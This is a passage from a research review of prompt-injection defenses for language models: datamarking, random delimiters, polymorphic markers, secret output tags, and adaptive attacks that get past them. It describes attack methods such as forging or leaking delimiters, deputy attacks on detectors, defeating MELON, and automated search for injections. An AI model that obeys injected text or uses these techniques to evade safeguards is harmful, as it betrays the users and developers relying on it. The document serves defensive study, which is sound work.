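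These results are evidence that markers can do more than prevent forgery. The documents were a fixed set of variations on a simple demand for a keyword, and Hines and colleagues do not mention any that imitated a marker. Preventing forgery therefore probably explains little of the improvement. Adding markers also made the warning effective on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the warning alone had hardly worked.

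Zero successes in 1,000 attempts would normally put the true success rate below about 0.3 percent, but only for attacks like those tested, and it is less clear how far the result extends to others. A demand for a lone keyword is easy to tell apart from a summary. Hines and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. They report the same trends under a looser count that treats such replies as successes.

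### The cost of marking

Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard tests covering reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, word meanings and the sentiment of film reviews. Encoding the text greatly reduced its scores because the model made mistakes while decoding it. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend using at least datamarking, and using encoding only with the most capable models.

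Their abstract reports attack success rates below 2 percent with minimal effect on tasks. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding got below 2 percent, and they advise against using encoding with that model. A model that misreads an encoded document may also misread the instruction hidden in it, so some of the protection may have come from poor comprehension. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues likewise describe base64 as one of the most effective defenses but say it can make models worse at some tasks.

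### Randomizing the marks

Hines and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the attacker has read the entire system prompt. They advise against delimiting because such an attacker could simply copy the delimiter. For datamarking, they suggest drawing a new marker before every request. If it has k characters from a set of N, an attacker's chance of guessing it is

1 / N^k.

A random five-character delimiter drawn from the 32 punctuation marks on a standard keyboard has 25 bits of entropy, so an attacker has about a 1 in 34 million chance of guessing it on one try. Each further character adds five bits.

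The positions of the marks can vary too. If the application marks only spaces, a text without spaces gets no marks, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting marks at random places between tokens.

A marker can also be hard to forge without being secret. They suggest a character from a part of the Unicode standard reserved for private use. Ordinary text shouldn't contain this character, and software can delete any copies from the document before adding its own. Base64 needs no secret either, because its output contains only letters, digits and three symbols, so an encoded email cannot contain a closing marker such as `>>`. They warn against simpler encodings that swap one letter for another, since an attacker could write text that becomes a readable instruction when the application encodes it.

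The choice of marking character had little effect on their results, so a random marker should work about as well as a caret against attacks that don't imitate the marker, and better against attacks that do. But for random markers they report only the odds that an attacker guesses correctly. Later tests examined how much randomizing helps against an attacker who knows the method, which their static documents could not show.

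Their objection to delimiting applies only to fixed delimiters, because a delimiter chosen at random for each request is as hard for an attacker to copy as a random datamark. Microsoft (2025) still listed spotlighting among its defenses, and Cyber Security News described the company's delimiters as randomized.

### Other evidence that models heed markers

Two studies from 2023 tested markers against more varied attacks and found much smaller benefits. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, put 75 different instructions into emails, web pages, tables and news articles, and another 50 into answers about programming. Each instruction appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the text. These are their first results for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

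| Task | No defense | Delimiters | Datamarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | 10.3% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Questions about web pages | 10.3% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Questions about tables | 14.3% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Summaries | 21.1% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| Questions about code | 42.0% | 33.4% | 41.2% |
| All tasks | 16.9% | 10.8% | 10.9% |

*Attack success rates. The delimiters are backticks.*

In Yi and colleagues' tests on summarization, datamarking stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the spotlighting tests, it stopped more than nine in ten on a model of the same name. Part of the gap may come from how successful attacks were counted, since Hines and colleagues note that the earlier study used something closer to their looser measure. The attacks also differed, and the spotlighting tests probably used weaker ones. The keyword attack is an instruction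 to do something unrelated to the model's task, and Yi and colleagues found that such instructions succeeded less often than instructions to change how the model did its task or to slip something malicious into the answer.

Backticks were the best of three delimiters for ordinary text but the worst for code. Yi and colleagues think this is because programming answers often contain backticks, which blurs the boundary. A random string would avoid that problem. But moving the outside text to an earlier turn of the conversation, without any special marker, reduced the overall rate to 7.7 percent, lower than with either kind of marking.

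*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compared random strings directly with other delimiters. It used GPT-4 and seven tasks, such as spotting spam and summarizing text. Each task served both as the application's task and as the one the attacker wanted done, which gives 49 combinations. The attack combined several known tricks, including Willison's pretense that the task was finished, and contained none of the delimiters. The table gives GPT-4's average score on the attacker's task, so lower is better for the defender:

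| Delimiter | All seven applications | Detecting duplicate sentences | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Three single quotes | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Random string | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| XML tags | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

*Averages calculated from the published results for each combination.*

GPT-4 averaged 0.76 when given these tasks directly, so the attack without a delimiter was about as effective as a direct request. Using a random string as the delimiter reduced the attack's score by 0.11, less than half as much as three quotation marks did. The random string made no difference in the summarizing application, which most resembles the assistant reading an email.

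One model is too little evidence that quotation marks are generally better than random strings. Without an attack, the quotation marks also lowered GPT-4's summarizing score from 0.38 to 0.22 and its grammar correction score from 0.48 to zero. The test sent the outside text as a user message, with a role tag that normally marks text the model should follow, which may have made every delimiter less effective. Still, the random string was unguessable and the attack did not involve guessing it, so the 0.64 measures how well the model kept to its task when the markers were intact.

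By 2024, researchers had shown that markers could change what a model did with the text inside them, but the protection ranged from almost complete to none. Hines and colleagues wrote that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They guessed that marking or encoding a text moves it into a different region of the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode properties of the input.

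Hines and colleagues compared this with old telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices over the same line at different frequencies. The different frequencies prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to produce the tones themselves and made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues wanted a similar separation for language models but saw no straightforward way to build it into the models of the time.

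## Markers that change with every request, 2025 and 2026

Hines and colleagues had suggested a new random marker for every request, but they reported only the odds of guessing it. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the idea on four models and worked out how much a correct guess helps an attacker.

### One pair out of 84

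Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA) is a defense that keeps a pool of 84 pairs of markers. For each request, the software picks a pair at random and puts the untrusted text between the two markers. The system prompt includes the pair and an instruction to ignore any commands between them. An attacker who has read the whole pool still has to guess which pair the next request will use.

If the pool has n pairs, the chance of a breach is

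P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

The first term is the chance of a correct guess, which Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues assume always succeeds. The second term is the chance that the guess is wrong but the attack still works, where p is the probability that an attack succeeds after a wrong guess.

| Pairs in the pool | Entropy | Breach if p = 5% | Breach if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6.4 bits | 6.1% | 2.2% |
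| 1,000 | 10 bits | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0% | 1.0% |

More entropy shrinks only the first term. With p at 5 percent, replacing the 84 pairs with an endless supply lowers the attacker's chance by 1.1 percentage points, while keeping the 84 pairs and reducing p to 1 percent lowers it by about 4. More entropy also helps little against repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 11 tries against 84 pairs and after 14 against an endless supply.

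### What lowers p

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues searched for markers with a low p. They designed 100 pairs, tested them against variations on 20 strong attacks, and kept 20 pairs. A language model then wrote new versions of the best ones over several rounds. For the final 84 pairs, p was at most 10 percent and averaged at most 5 percent.

Length mattered more than the choice of symbols, and markers of ten or more characters consistently did better than shorter ones. Labels such as BEGIN also helped. Emoji never brought p below 10 percent, perhaps because the model treated them as decoration. This is some evidence for Schulhoff's advice to use longer strings. The longer markers were no harder to guess, since a pair from a known pool of 84 has 6.4 bits of entropy whatever its length, so the extra length must have worked by making the boundary clearer to the model.

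The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. They tried five wordings on an agent that used GPT-3.5 to summarize text, keeping the pool and therefore the entropy the same. With the best wording, which stated where the input was and told the model to ignore instructions in it, 21 percent of attacks succeeded. With the worst, which called the enclosed area a "VALID INPUT ZONE" and announced a "CODE RED" for external commands, 95 percent succeeded. The rate was about 46 percent for two others.

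They then ran 1,200 attacks of 12 types five times each on four models, using their best markers and wording. The attacks came from earlier research or were variations on it, so the measured rates are close to p. The last column uses their formula to add the chance of a correct guess from the pool.

| Model | Measured success rate | With a guess from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | 3.0% |
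| GPT-4 | 1.92% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | 9.3% |

Guessing the pair would account for about 40 percent of the attacker's chance of success on GPT-3.5, but only about an eighth on Llama. A pool of 84 pairs is therefore small for a model that follows its markers well. Llama was weakest against attacks that asked it to play a role, which succeeded 33 percent of the time, and attacks that told it to disregard earlier instructions, which succeeded 25 percent of the time.

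These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of the defense. The published tables do not show how often the same attacks succeed with no markers or with a single fixed pair. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues also selected the markers using variations on attacks from the collection they later used for testing. They do not explain why GPT-3.5 had a rate of 21 percent with the best wording in one experiment and under 2 percent in the other. The first experiment probably used harder attacks or weaker markers.

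### A fresh 96-bit marker

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the pool with a generator. For every request, software combines the time, a session number and 16 random bytes and runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. Each marker contains the word BEGIN or END and 24 hexadecimal digits of the result, between rows of equals signs. The 24 digits amount to 96 bits, so the 1/n in the formula is practically zero.

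They compared this with the original pool on Llama 3.3 70B, using a disguised, urgent-sounding injection that another research group had published after the first PPA experiments. The injection succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the pool and 38 of 100 against fresh markers. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 80 to 93 percent and 29 to 48 percent, do not overlap. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate was 45 percent against the pool and 38 percent against fresh markers, a difference that could easily be chance.

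Eighty-eight percent is far above the 8 percent that Llama averaged in the earlier test of the same defense. The value of p depends on the attack and the model, and an average over many attacks can hide one that nearly always works. Dorzhiev and Liu also tested a single text from the earlier collection, one that splits its instruction into parts. It succeeded 87 percent of the time against the pool on Llama, while the earlier average for that type of attack was 1.6 percent. Both figures can be right, because each type had at least 100 texts, and one text with an 87 percent success rate adds less than a percentage point to such an average. An attacker would use that text. Fresh markers reduced that text's success rate to 13 percent over 30 attempts.

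The fresh markers did not visibly worsen answers to harmless requests. On 100 such requests, a language model acting as judge scored the answers an average of 5.00 out of 5 with the markers and 4.96 without any defense.

### Secrecy or format?

Unlike the markers in the pool, the generated markers are unpredictable and all have the same long, labeled format. Either difference could have caused the drop from 88 to 38 percent.

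Secrecy is the less likely cause, because the injection was a fixed text and nothing in Dorzhiev and Liu's description suggests that it imitated any marker in the pool. The format is a plausible cause, since length and labels had already made a difference within the original pool. Dorzhiev and Liu did not test a fixed marker in the new format, which would have shown how much the format contributes.

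Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison close to this missing control in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They studied injected text that imitates data the model trusts, such as the name of an email's sender, rather than giving the model instructions. They tested a defense that adds random characters to the labels in the data, and recorded results separately for attacks with no random characters, the wrong ones and the right ones. Attacks with the right ones show how well the same format protects the model when the characters are not secret.

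One set of tests used JSON, a common format in which every value follows a field name. Choi and colleagues added a random six-character suffix to each field name and told the model to trust only fields that had it. If the characters are lowercase letters and digits, as in their example, the suffix has 31 bits of entropy. The other set used descriptions of web pages, in which they replaced the number that identifies each button with a random identifier. These are the ranges for six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

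| Defense and attacker's guess | JSON data | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| No random characters in the labels | 31–43% | 33–100% |
| Random, attacker makes no guess | 0–3% | 0% |
| Random, attacker guesses wrong | 0–1.5% | 0% |
| Random, attacker guesses right | 0–3% | 60–100% |

*Attack success rates.*

On web pages, the protection came entirely from keeping the identifier secret. The attack depends on a fake button with the same identifier as a real one, so the attacker needs the exact identifier, much as an attack on memory needs an exact address. In the JSON tests, an attacker who knew the suffix did no better than one who didn't, so a public suffix would have worked about as well as a secret one. Choi and colleagues do not explain this result. The suffix and the instruction to check for it may have made the models pay closer attention to which fields were real.

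This result is surprising because, without the suffix, attacks on GPT-5.2 that used fake fields with the wrong punctuation succeeded 36 to 43 percent of the time, about as often as those with better imitations. The defense also slightly reduced two models' accuracy on JSON when there was no attack, by 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Random suffixes were less effective when GPT-5.2 worked as an agent with tools, reducing the success rate of 108 attacks from 49 to 29 percent. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a list of transactions. The agent included the payment in the total even though it had the wrong suffix. In Evans and colleagues' terms, this is circumvention, because the attack uses nothing that depends on the secret.

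A developer's test also suggests that secrecy isn't the main benefit of random delimiters. Whetlan's 2026 blog post, *I Tested Delimiter-Based Prompt Injection Defense Across 13 LLMs*, describes about 5,500 trials in which models summarized a document containing an injection. The models resisted 60.7 percent of the injections without delimiters and 89.7 percent with random delimiters of 128 hexadecimal digits. Some injections contained the real delimiter, which an attacker could never have guessed, and the models still resisted 89.3 percent of those.

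Whetlan did not test a fixed delimiter, and counted an injection as successful only if a particular string appeared in the summary. Results also varied widely between models. Two Claude models resisted every injection with or without delimiters. Delimiters raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance from 37 to 100 percent, but Qwen Turbo reached only 59 percent with them. As with PPA, the wording could matter more than the marker. A short rule saying that the enclosed text was only data stopped 96 percent of injections on average, compared with 89 percent for an explanation of why the text might be hostile. On Kimi, the figures were 98 and 50 percent.

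### When the model repeats its marker

Because a marker has to be in the prompt, the model can repeat it in an answer. Dorzhiev and Liu measured how often Llama did this. When an injection contained made-up boundary markers, Llama revealed the real markers in 47 percent of attempts if the real ones came from the pool, and in none if they were freshly generated. When an injection contained an instruction to repeat the markers, Llama revealed both kinds every time.

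The second injection rarely achieved anything else, taking over the model's task in 7 percent of attempts against the pool and in none against fresh markers. Dorzhiev and Liu present the main advantage of fresh markers as making a leak useless for later requests. But this advantage over the pool is small if the attacker has already read the pool, because knowing the last pair used doesn't help predict the next one, and each pair has a 1 in 84 chance of coming up. The advantage over a single fixed marker is much larger.

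Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran into the problem with markers that last for a whole session. *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* describes adding a random sequence to the XML tags in a prompt and telling the model to follow only instructions inside those tags. When the model used a tag in its answer, it included the sequence, so the user could read it. A user who knew the sequence could then write fake instructions that the model might be more likely to follow than it would have been without the defense. AWS then put all the instructions inside one pair of tags whose name is only the random sequence. This stopped the leaks in AWS's tests, but the guidance gives no figures.

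Telling a model not to reveal a secret is unreliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published in April, reports tests of three models with secrets in their prompts. An automated attacker that adapted after failed attempts extracted every secret from all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked theirs within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defense that worked was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Dorzhiev and Liu recommend a similar filter for strings that look like markers.

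How much a leak matters also depends on who sees the answer. A chatbot's user reads every reply and can use a leaked marker in the next message. Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually doesn't see the assistant's summary, so they would need another way to obtain the marker.

Dorzhiev and Liu's hash function uses no secret key, so anyone who can read the time, session number and random bytes in a server's logs can calculate the marker. They recommend adding a key that only the application knows.

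### Secret tags on the answer

In all of these designs, the model has to decide whether to obey the text between the markers. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) moves part of that decision into software. The model may respond to every instruction, including injected ones, as long as it labels each response correctly. The application then discards any response that did not come from the user's request.

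FATH generates five secret tags for every query. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text in the input. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its authorized response (to the user) and its unauthorized response (to anything else) in the output. The prompt includes examples of correctly labeled answers. A simple program then extracts the authorized response and shows the user only that. If an email asks for a poem about pandas, the model may write one, but it should put it under the tag for unauthorized responses, where the user never sees it.

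The tags in the published examples have eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits. The program accepts only an exact match, so an attacker cannot get an answer through with an invented tag. But the model has the right tag, and an attacker can try to get the model to use it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested FATH with attacks adapted to its design. None succeeded on GPT-3.5. On the smaller Llama 3 8B, 26 to 34 percent succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal, compared with 60 to 98 percent without a defense. In a separate test of agents with tools, no attacks succeeded on either model. They also optimized attack strings with Llama's gradients, averaging over five sets of tags as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over random image transformations. Those strings worked 70 percent of the time on the undefended model and never against FATH.

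They then removed parts of the defense to find out what each contributed on GPT-3.5:

| Version of FATH | Standard attack | Attack aimed at the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 0% |
| Without the secret tags | 0–1% | 6–18% |
| Without the policy for labeling answers | 1–6% | 34–56% |

*Ranges over three attack goals.*

The labeling policy stopped more attacks than the secret tags, which made almost no difference until the attacker targeted the defense. The tags then stopped the last 6 to 18 percent of attacks. Secret delimiters on the input alone would have left the attacker a good chance of success, and another result supports this. An attack that used new random strings as false boundaries succeeded 69 to 100 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 against a simpler defense that only separated instructions from outside text.

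FATH made the models' ordinary answers worse. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the average rating fell from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10 for GPT-3.5's own answers and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama's. Wang, Wu and colleagues think this may be because the program removes the model's reasoning from the answer. Developers also have to write new prompts by hand for each application.

### What companies recommend

Random markers add little processing time, which helps to explain why companies recommend them despite the mixed evidence. PPA adds 0.06 milliseconds to a request, according to Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, while a filter that runs a second model takes 30 to 500 milliseconds.

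Salesforce tells developers not to rely on fixed markers such as triple quotation marks, and to combine random strings with "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the instructions after the untrusted text. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, sandwiching alone reduced a standard attack's success rate from 61–84 percent to 1–16 percent. An attack designed to defeat sandwiching succeeded 47–66 percent of the time.

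AWS recommends a new random tag for every request in Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that a separate safety filter checks only the parts of a prompt inside the tags. If the tag is predictable, a user can close it early and put harmful text after it, where the filter won't check. The tag therefore has to be secret, as the identifiers on Choi and colleagues' web pages did. The random part of the tag is a suffix, which AWS allows to be 1 to 20 letters and digits long. Twenty random characters have about 119 bits of entropy, but the three-character suffix in AWS's example has at most 18.

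Other developers use markers that need no secrecy. Anthropic, which develops Claude, advises developers to put untrusted content only in tool results, so that the role tag shows where it came from. The AI agent OpenClaw encloses outside text in labeled boundary markers and deletes imitations of common role tags from it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that this doesn't replace restricted permissions, human approval or sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. The database company Supabase wrapped database query results in warnings to the model. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* reports that this and other guardrails reduced the risk without eliminating it, and tells customers never to connect AI agents directly to a live product's data.

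Microsoft classifies its randomized delimiters as a probabilistic defense, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not guarantee that they fail. It compares a different part of its strategy to ASLR: the measures that limit the damage after an injection has succeeded, such as restricting which files the assistant can read and blocking known ways of sending data out.

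## Tests by attackers who know the defense, 2025 and 2026

Most tests of defenses that mark outside text used static attacks. In 2025, two groups of researchers ran adaptive attacks against one such defense, Microsoft's spotlighting.

### Spotlighting on Gemini

Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a calendar tool and conversations that contained the user's passport number. When the user asked for a summary of a meeting invitation, text planted in the invitation was meant to make the model write the number into the shared calendar event. For their version of spotlighting, they inserted a special control token throughout the invitation and told the model not to trust instructions between these tokens.

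Three programs wrote the attacks. Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write and revise requests in ordinary language. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps the ones that make the model more likely to comply. The researchers first ran each program on the undefended model and tried the resulting attacks on the defended one, then ran the programs directly on the defended model.

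| Attack program | No defense | Spotlighting, attack prepared without it | Spotlighting, attack prepared against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

*Success rate of each program's best text on conversations it had not seen.*

An attacker can choose the best program. Against that program, spotlighting reduced the success rate from 100 percent to 75 percent for attackers who had not prepared for it, and to 82 percent for those who had. It also did not lengthen TAP's search, which found its best text after 1,080 queries to the defended model, compared with 4,320 to the undefended one. Spotlighting would have appeared to work well in a test that used only the first two programs and only attacks prepared on the undefended model.

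Two defenses without markers did much better. A warning after the invitation, telling the model not to reveal private information, held the best adaptive attack to a 10.8 percent success rate. A separate model that compared the assistant's planned action with the user's request, without seeing the invitation, held it to 3.0 percent. This test suits both defenses because a user who asks for a summary clearly doesn't want a passport number written into a calendar. Shi and colleagues expect such defenses to struggle with more complex attacks. Comparing the action with the user's request could also miss an attack whose goal resembles what the user wanted.

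### Cutting up the attack's words

In earlier experiments on Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues looked into why spotlighting helped. They inserted the control token after every eight characters, wherever that fell in a word. With a caret in place of the token, a harmless sentence would become:

`The meet^ing has ^moved to^ Friday.`

The model normally reads "meeting" as one token or a few familiar ones, but now it gets two fragments. After varying the settings, the researchers concluded that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens in this way, which made the model less likely to act on the attack. The model could still summarize ordinary emails about as well as before.

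If they are right, spotlighting protected Gemini much as SmoothLLM's random typing errors protect against optimized strings. It disrupted the attack without requiring the model to respect any boundary. Shi and colleagues therefore expect it to work poorly in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a whole word and survives the cutting. They report no test of this and give no figures for the experiments behind the conclusion.

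Their other results on Gemini 1.5 are consistent with it. Without a defense, attacks on an email task succeeded 82 to 99 percent of the time. Spotlighting reduced this to between 0 and 3 percent on the smaller model, Flash, but only to between 3 and 33 percent on the more capable Pro, which may be better at reading broken words. Empty replies could also explain the difference, because they count as failed attacks and Flash often returned them under two of the three attacks, up to 68 percent of the time.

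This explanation applies only to markers inserted within the text. Random strings placed before and after an email don't split any of its words, so any protection they provide must come from something else.

### Twelve defenses and a competition

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. They tested spotlighting with 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant uses tools such as email and Slack while one of them returns an injection.

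Their search program had a language model propose injections, showed it how the assistant reacted, and let it try again, up to 800 times per combination. For comparison, they also ran a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo:

| Model | Fixed attack, no defense | Fixed attack, spotlighting | Search, no defense | Search, spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
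| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |

*Attack success rates. For the search, an attack counts as successful if any of its tries worked.*

In their summary, Nasr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against spotlighting from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent. The 1 percent comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without spotlighting, it followed only 5 percent of them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack, so there was little protection for the adaptive attack to remove.

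GPT-5 Mini is an exception that the summary leaves out. Spotlighting reduced the search's success on it from 75 to 47 percent, a large difference for 80 combinations. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have defeated GPT-5 Mini too, and they note that results vary a lot between runs of the search.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, all in one Slack scenario. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44 percent of submissions succeeded with spotlighting and 29 percent without it. On Grok 4, 3 percent succeeded with it and 11 percent without it. These rates are poor evidence that spotlighting helps or hurts, because the prizes rewarded short attacks, which encouraged participants to resubmit shortened versions of ones that had already worked.

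Spotlighting has also done little to stop fixed attacks on newer models. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks on two open models. With spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from 39.5 to 43.9 percent on Gemma 4 and fell from 11.7 to 11.4 percent on Nemotron 3 Nano. Hines and colleagues reported near-complete protection in 2024, but mostly from datamarking and encoding, which AgentDojo does not use.

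### Would random markers have held?

AgentDojo's standard version of spotlighting, described by Dhouib and colleagues, puts every tool result between the marks « and ». The marks never change, so an attacker can copy them, which is why Hines and colleagues had advised against fixed delimiters. Nasr and colleagues do not describe their markers, but they implemented spotlighting on AgentDojo and call the markers delimiter tokens, so they probably used this weak version. Their 99 percent result applies to random markers only if the successful attacks did not depend on knowing the marker.

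Several details suggest that they did not. Nasr and colleagues print two successful attacks on spotlighting, and neither contains a delimiter. The kinds of attack that succeeded did not differ measurably with and without spotlighting, although forged delimiters would have helped only against spotlighting. On Gemini, the median number of tries before the first success was 14 with spotlighting and 13 without it, and spotlighting did not change the median on Llama or MetaSecAlign. The people in the competition also did not know that some of the assistants had a defense.

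If nearly all of these attacks would have worked without copying a delimiter, then p, the chance of success after a wrong guess in Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues' formula, would be close to 99 percent on three of the four models. In that case, replacing « and » with unguessable strings of similar prominence would not have changed p.

Longer and clearer markers could still have lowered p. Dorzhiev and Liu's fresh markers seem to have lowered it through their format, but they were tested against a fixed injection. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues report an adaptive search against long, labeled markers that change with every request. The 2025 results make it unlikely that secrecy alone would have stopped the search, but they don't include a success rate for the best random markers.

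A formal analysis from November, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), leaves the same uncertainty. It treats marking as any transformation that gives different texts different marked versions, so no information is lost. A model could in principle undo every such transformation and respond to the marked text as it would to the original. If an assistant using such a model leaks data without spotlighting, it also leaks data with spotlighting. The same assistant would be secure with a model that never obeys marked text, so its security depends on an assumption about the model that no analysis of the surrounding software can check. This result concerns the worst possible model and does not predict how often a real one will fail.

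### Defenses built on a secret

Two of the 12 defenses use a secret to detect injections, so Nasr and colleagues could test more directly what secrecy is worth.

Data Sentinel tells a separate detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text as unsafe, because the text has probably redirected the detector. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write attacks against it, using two simple tasks, judging sentiment and spotting spam. Every attack got past the detector, and the main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

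The attacker did not need to learn the key because the detector already had it and only needed to keep repeating it. Evans and colleagues would call this a deputy attack, since the program applies the secret on the attacker's behalf. A longer or newer key would not help. The attacker did have an unrealistic advantage, because the training score depended partly on how likely the detector was to repeat the key, which an outsider might not be able to measure.

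MELON runs the assistant twice, first with the user's real request and then with a neutral request to summarize what the tools returned. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection rather than the user. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 percent of cases without information about MELON. It happened to find injections that took effect only in the real run. When the attacking model had details of the paper and the implementation, the rate rose to 95 percent.

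Hiding the design lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but MELON's developers have published the design, and under Kerckhoffs's principle the relevant rate is 95 percent. A developer could publish the method and still draw a new neutral request at random each time, which Nasr and colleagues did not test. An attacker who knows the method but not the draw should do at least as well as one who knows neither, so randomizing the request would probably not have brought the rate much below 76 percent. By contrast, an attack that needs a random memory address almost never succeeds without it.

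The comparison with a memory address makes MELON look slightly weaker than it is, because the 76 percent counts any success within 800 tries. Secrecy may help more when the attacker gets only a few tries. In the competition, where participants did not know about the defense, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, the share rose from 1.9 to 2.4 percent. Participants still found 69 successful attacks in all.

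### Injection rates in 2026

The models in these tests are now old, and their successors resist injections much better. Three companies have published or supplied figures for newer ones:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by an automated attacker | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect injections | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
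| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attacks by a team of agents | 34% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August that indirect injections succeeded about 60 to 75 times as often as direct ones in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6.

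VentureBeat took the browser figures from Anthropic's system card of May 2026, the document that accompanies a new model. The same model had a rate of 31.5 percent per attempt without safeguards and 0.5 percent with added safeguards. An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, had a rate of 50.7 percent without them. The coding figures, which Digital Applied (2026) cites from the system card for Fable 5, are for an attacker allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

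These rates can't be used to rank the companies, because each test had its own attacks, tasks and number of attempts. They also don't show the effect of markers alone, because they measure a trained model, sometimes with other safeguards.

A low success rate can also mean the attacks are out of date. Shi and colleagues saw this when Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. Attacks that had succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers ran TAP directly on the new model, it found a text that worked in 94.6 percent of the calendar conversations.

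In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the exercise in November with current models. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models follow fewer than 1 percent of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competition. The only adaptive attack program available for download also rarely succeeds, even on the previous generation of models. The researchers therefore built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents work on the same injection and share notes and their best results.

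They tested it on 100 scenarios in which the injection asks for a harmless but unrelated action. For example, a user books a tutoring session and the injection asks the assistant to record someone's vital signs. A model may refuse a dangerous request because of its content, without detecting that it came from the wrong source. Harmless requests remove that reason to refuse, so the test measures whether the model keeps to its user's instructions. Using harmless requests also makes the rates hard to compare with those for attacks that steal data.

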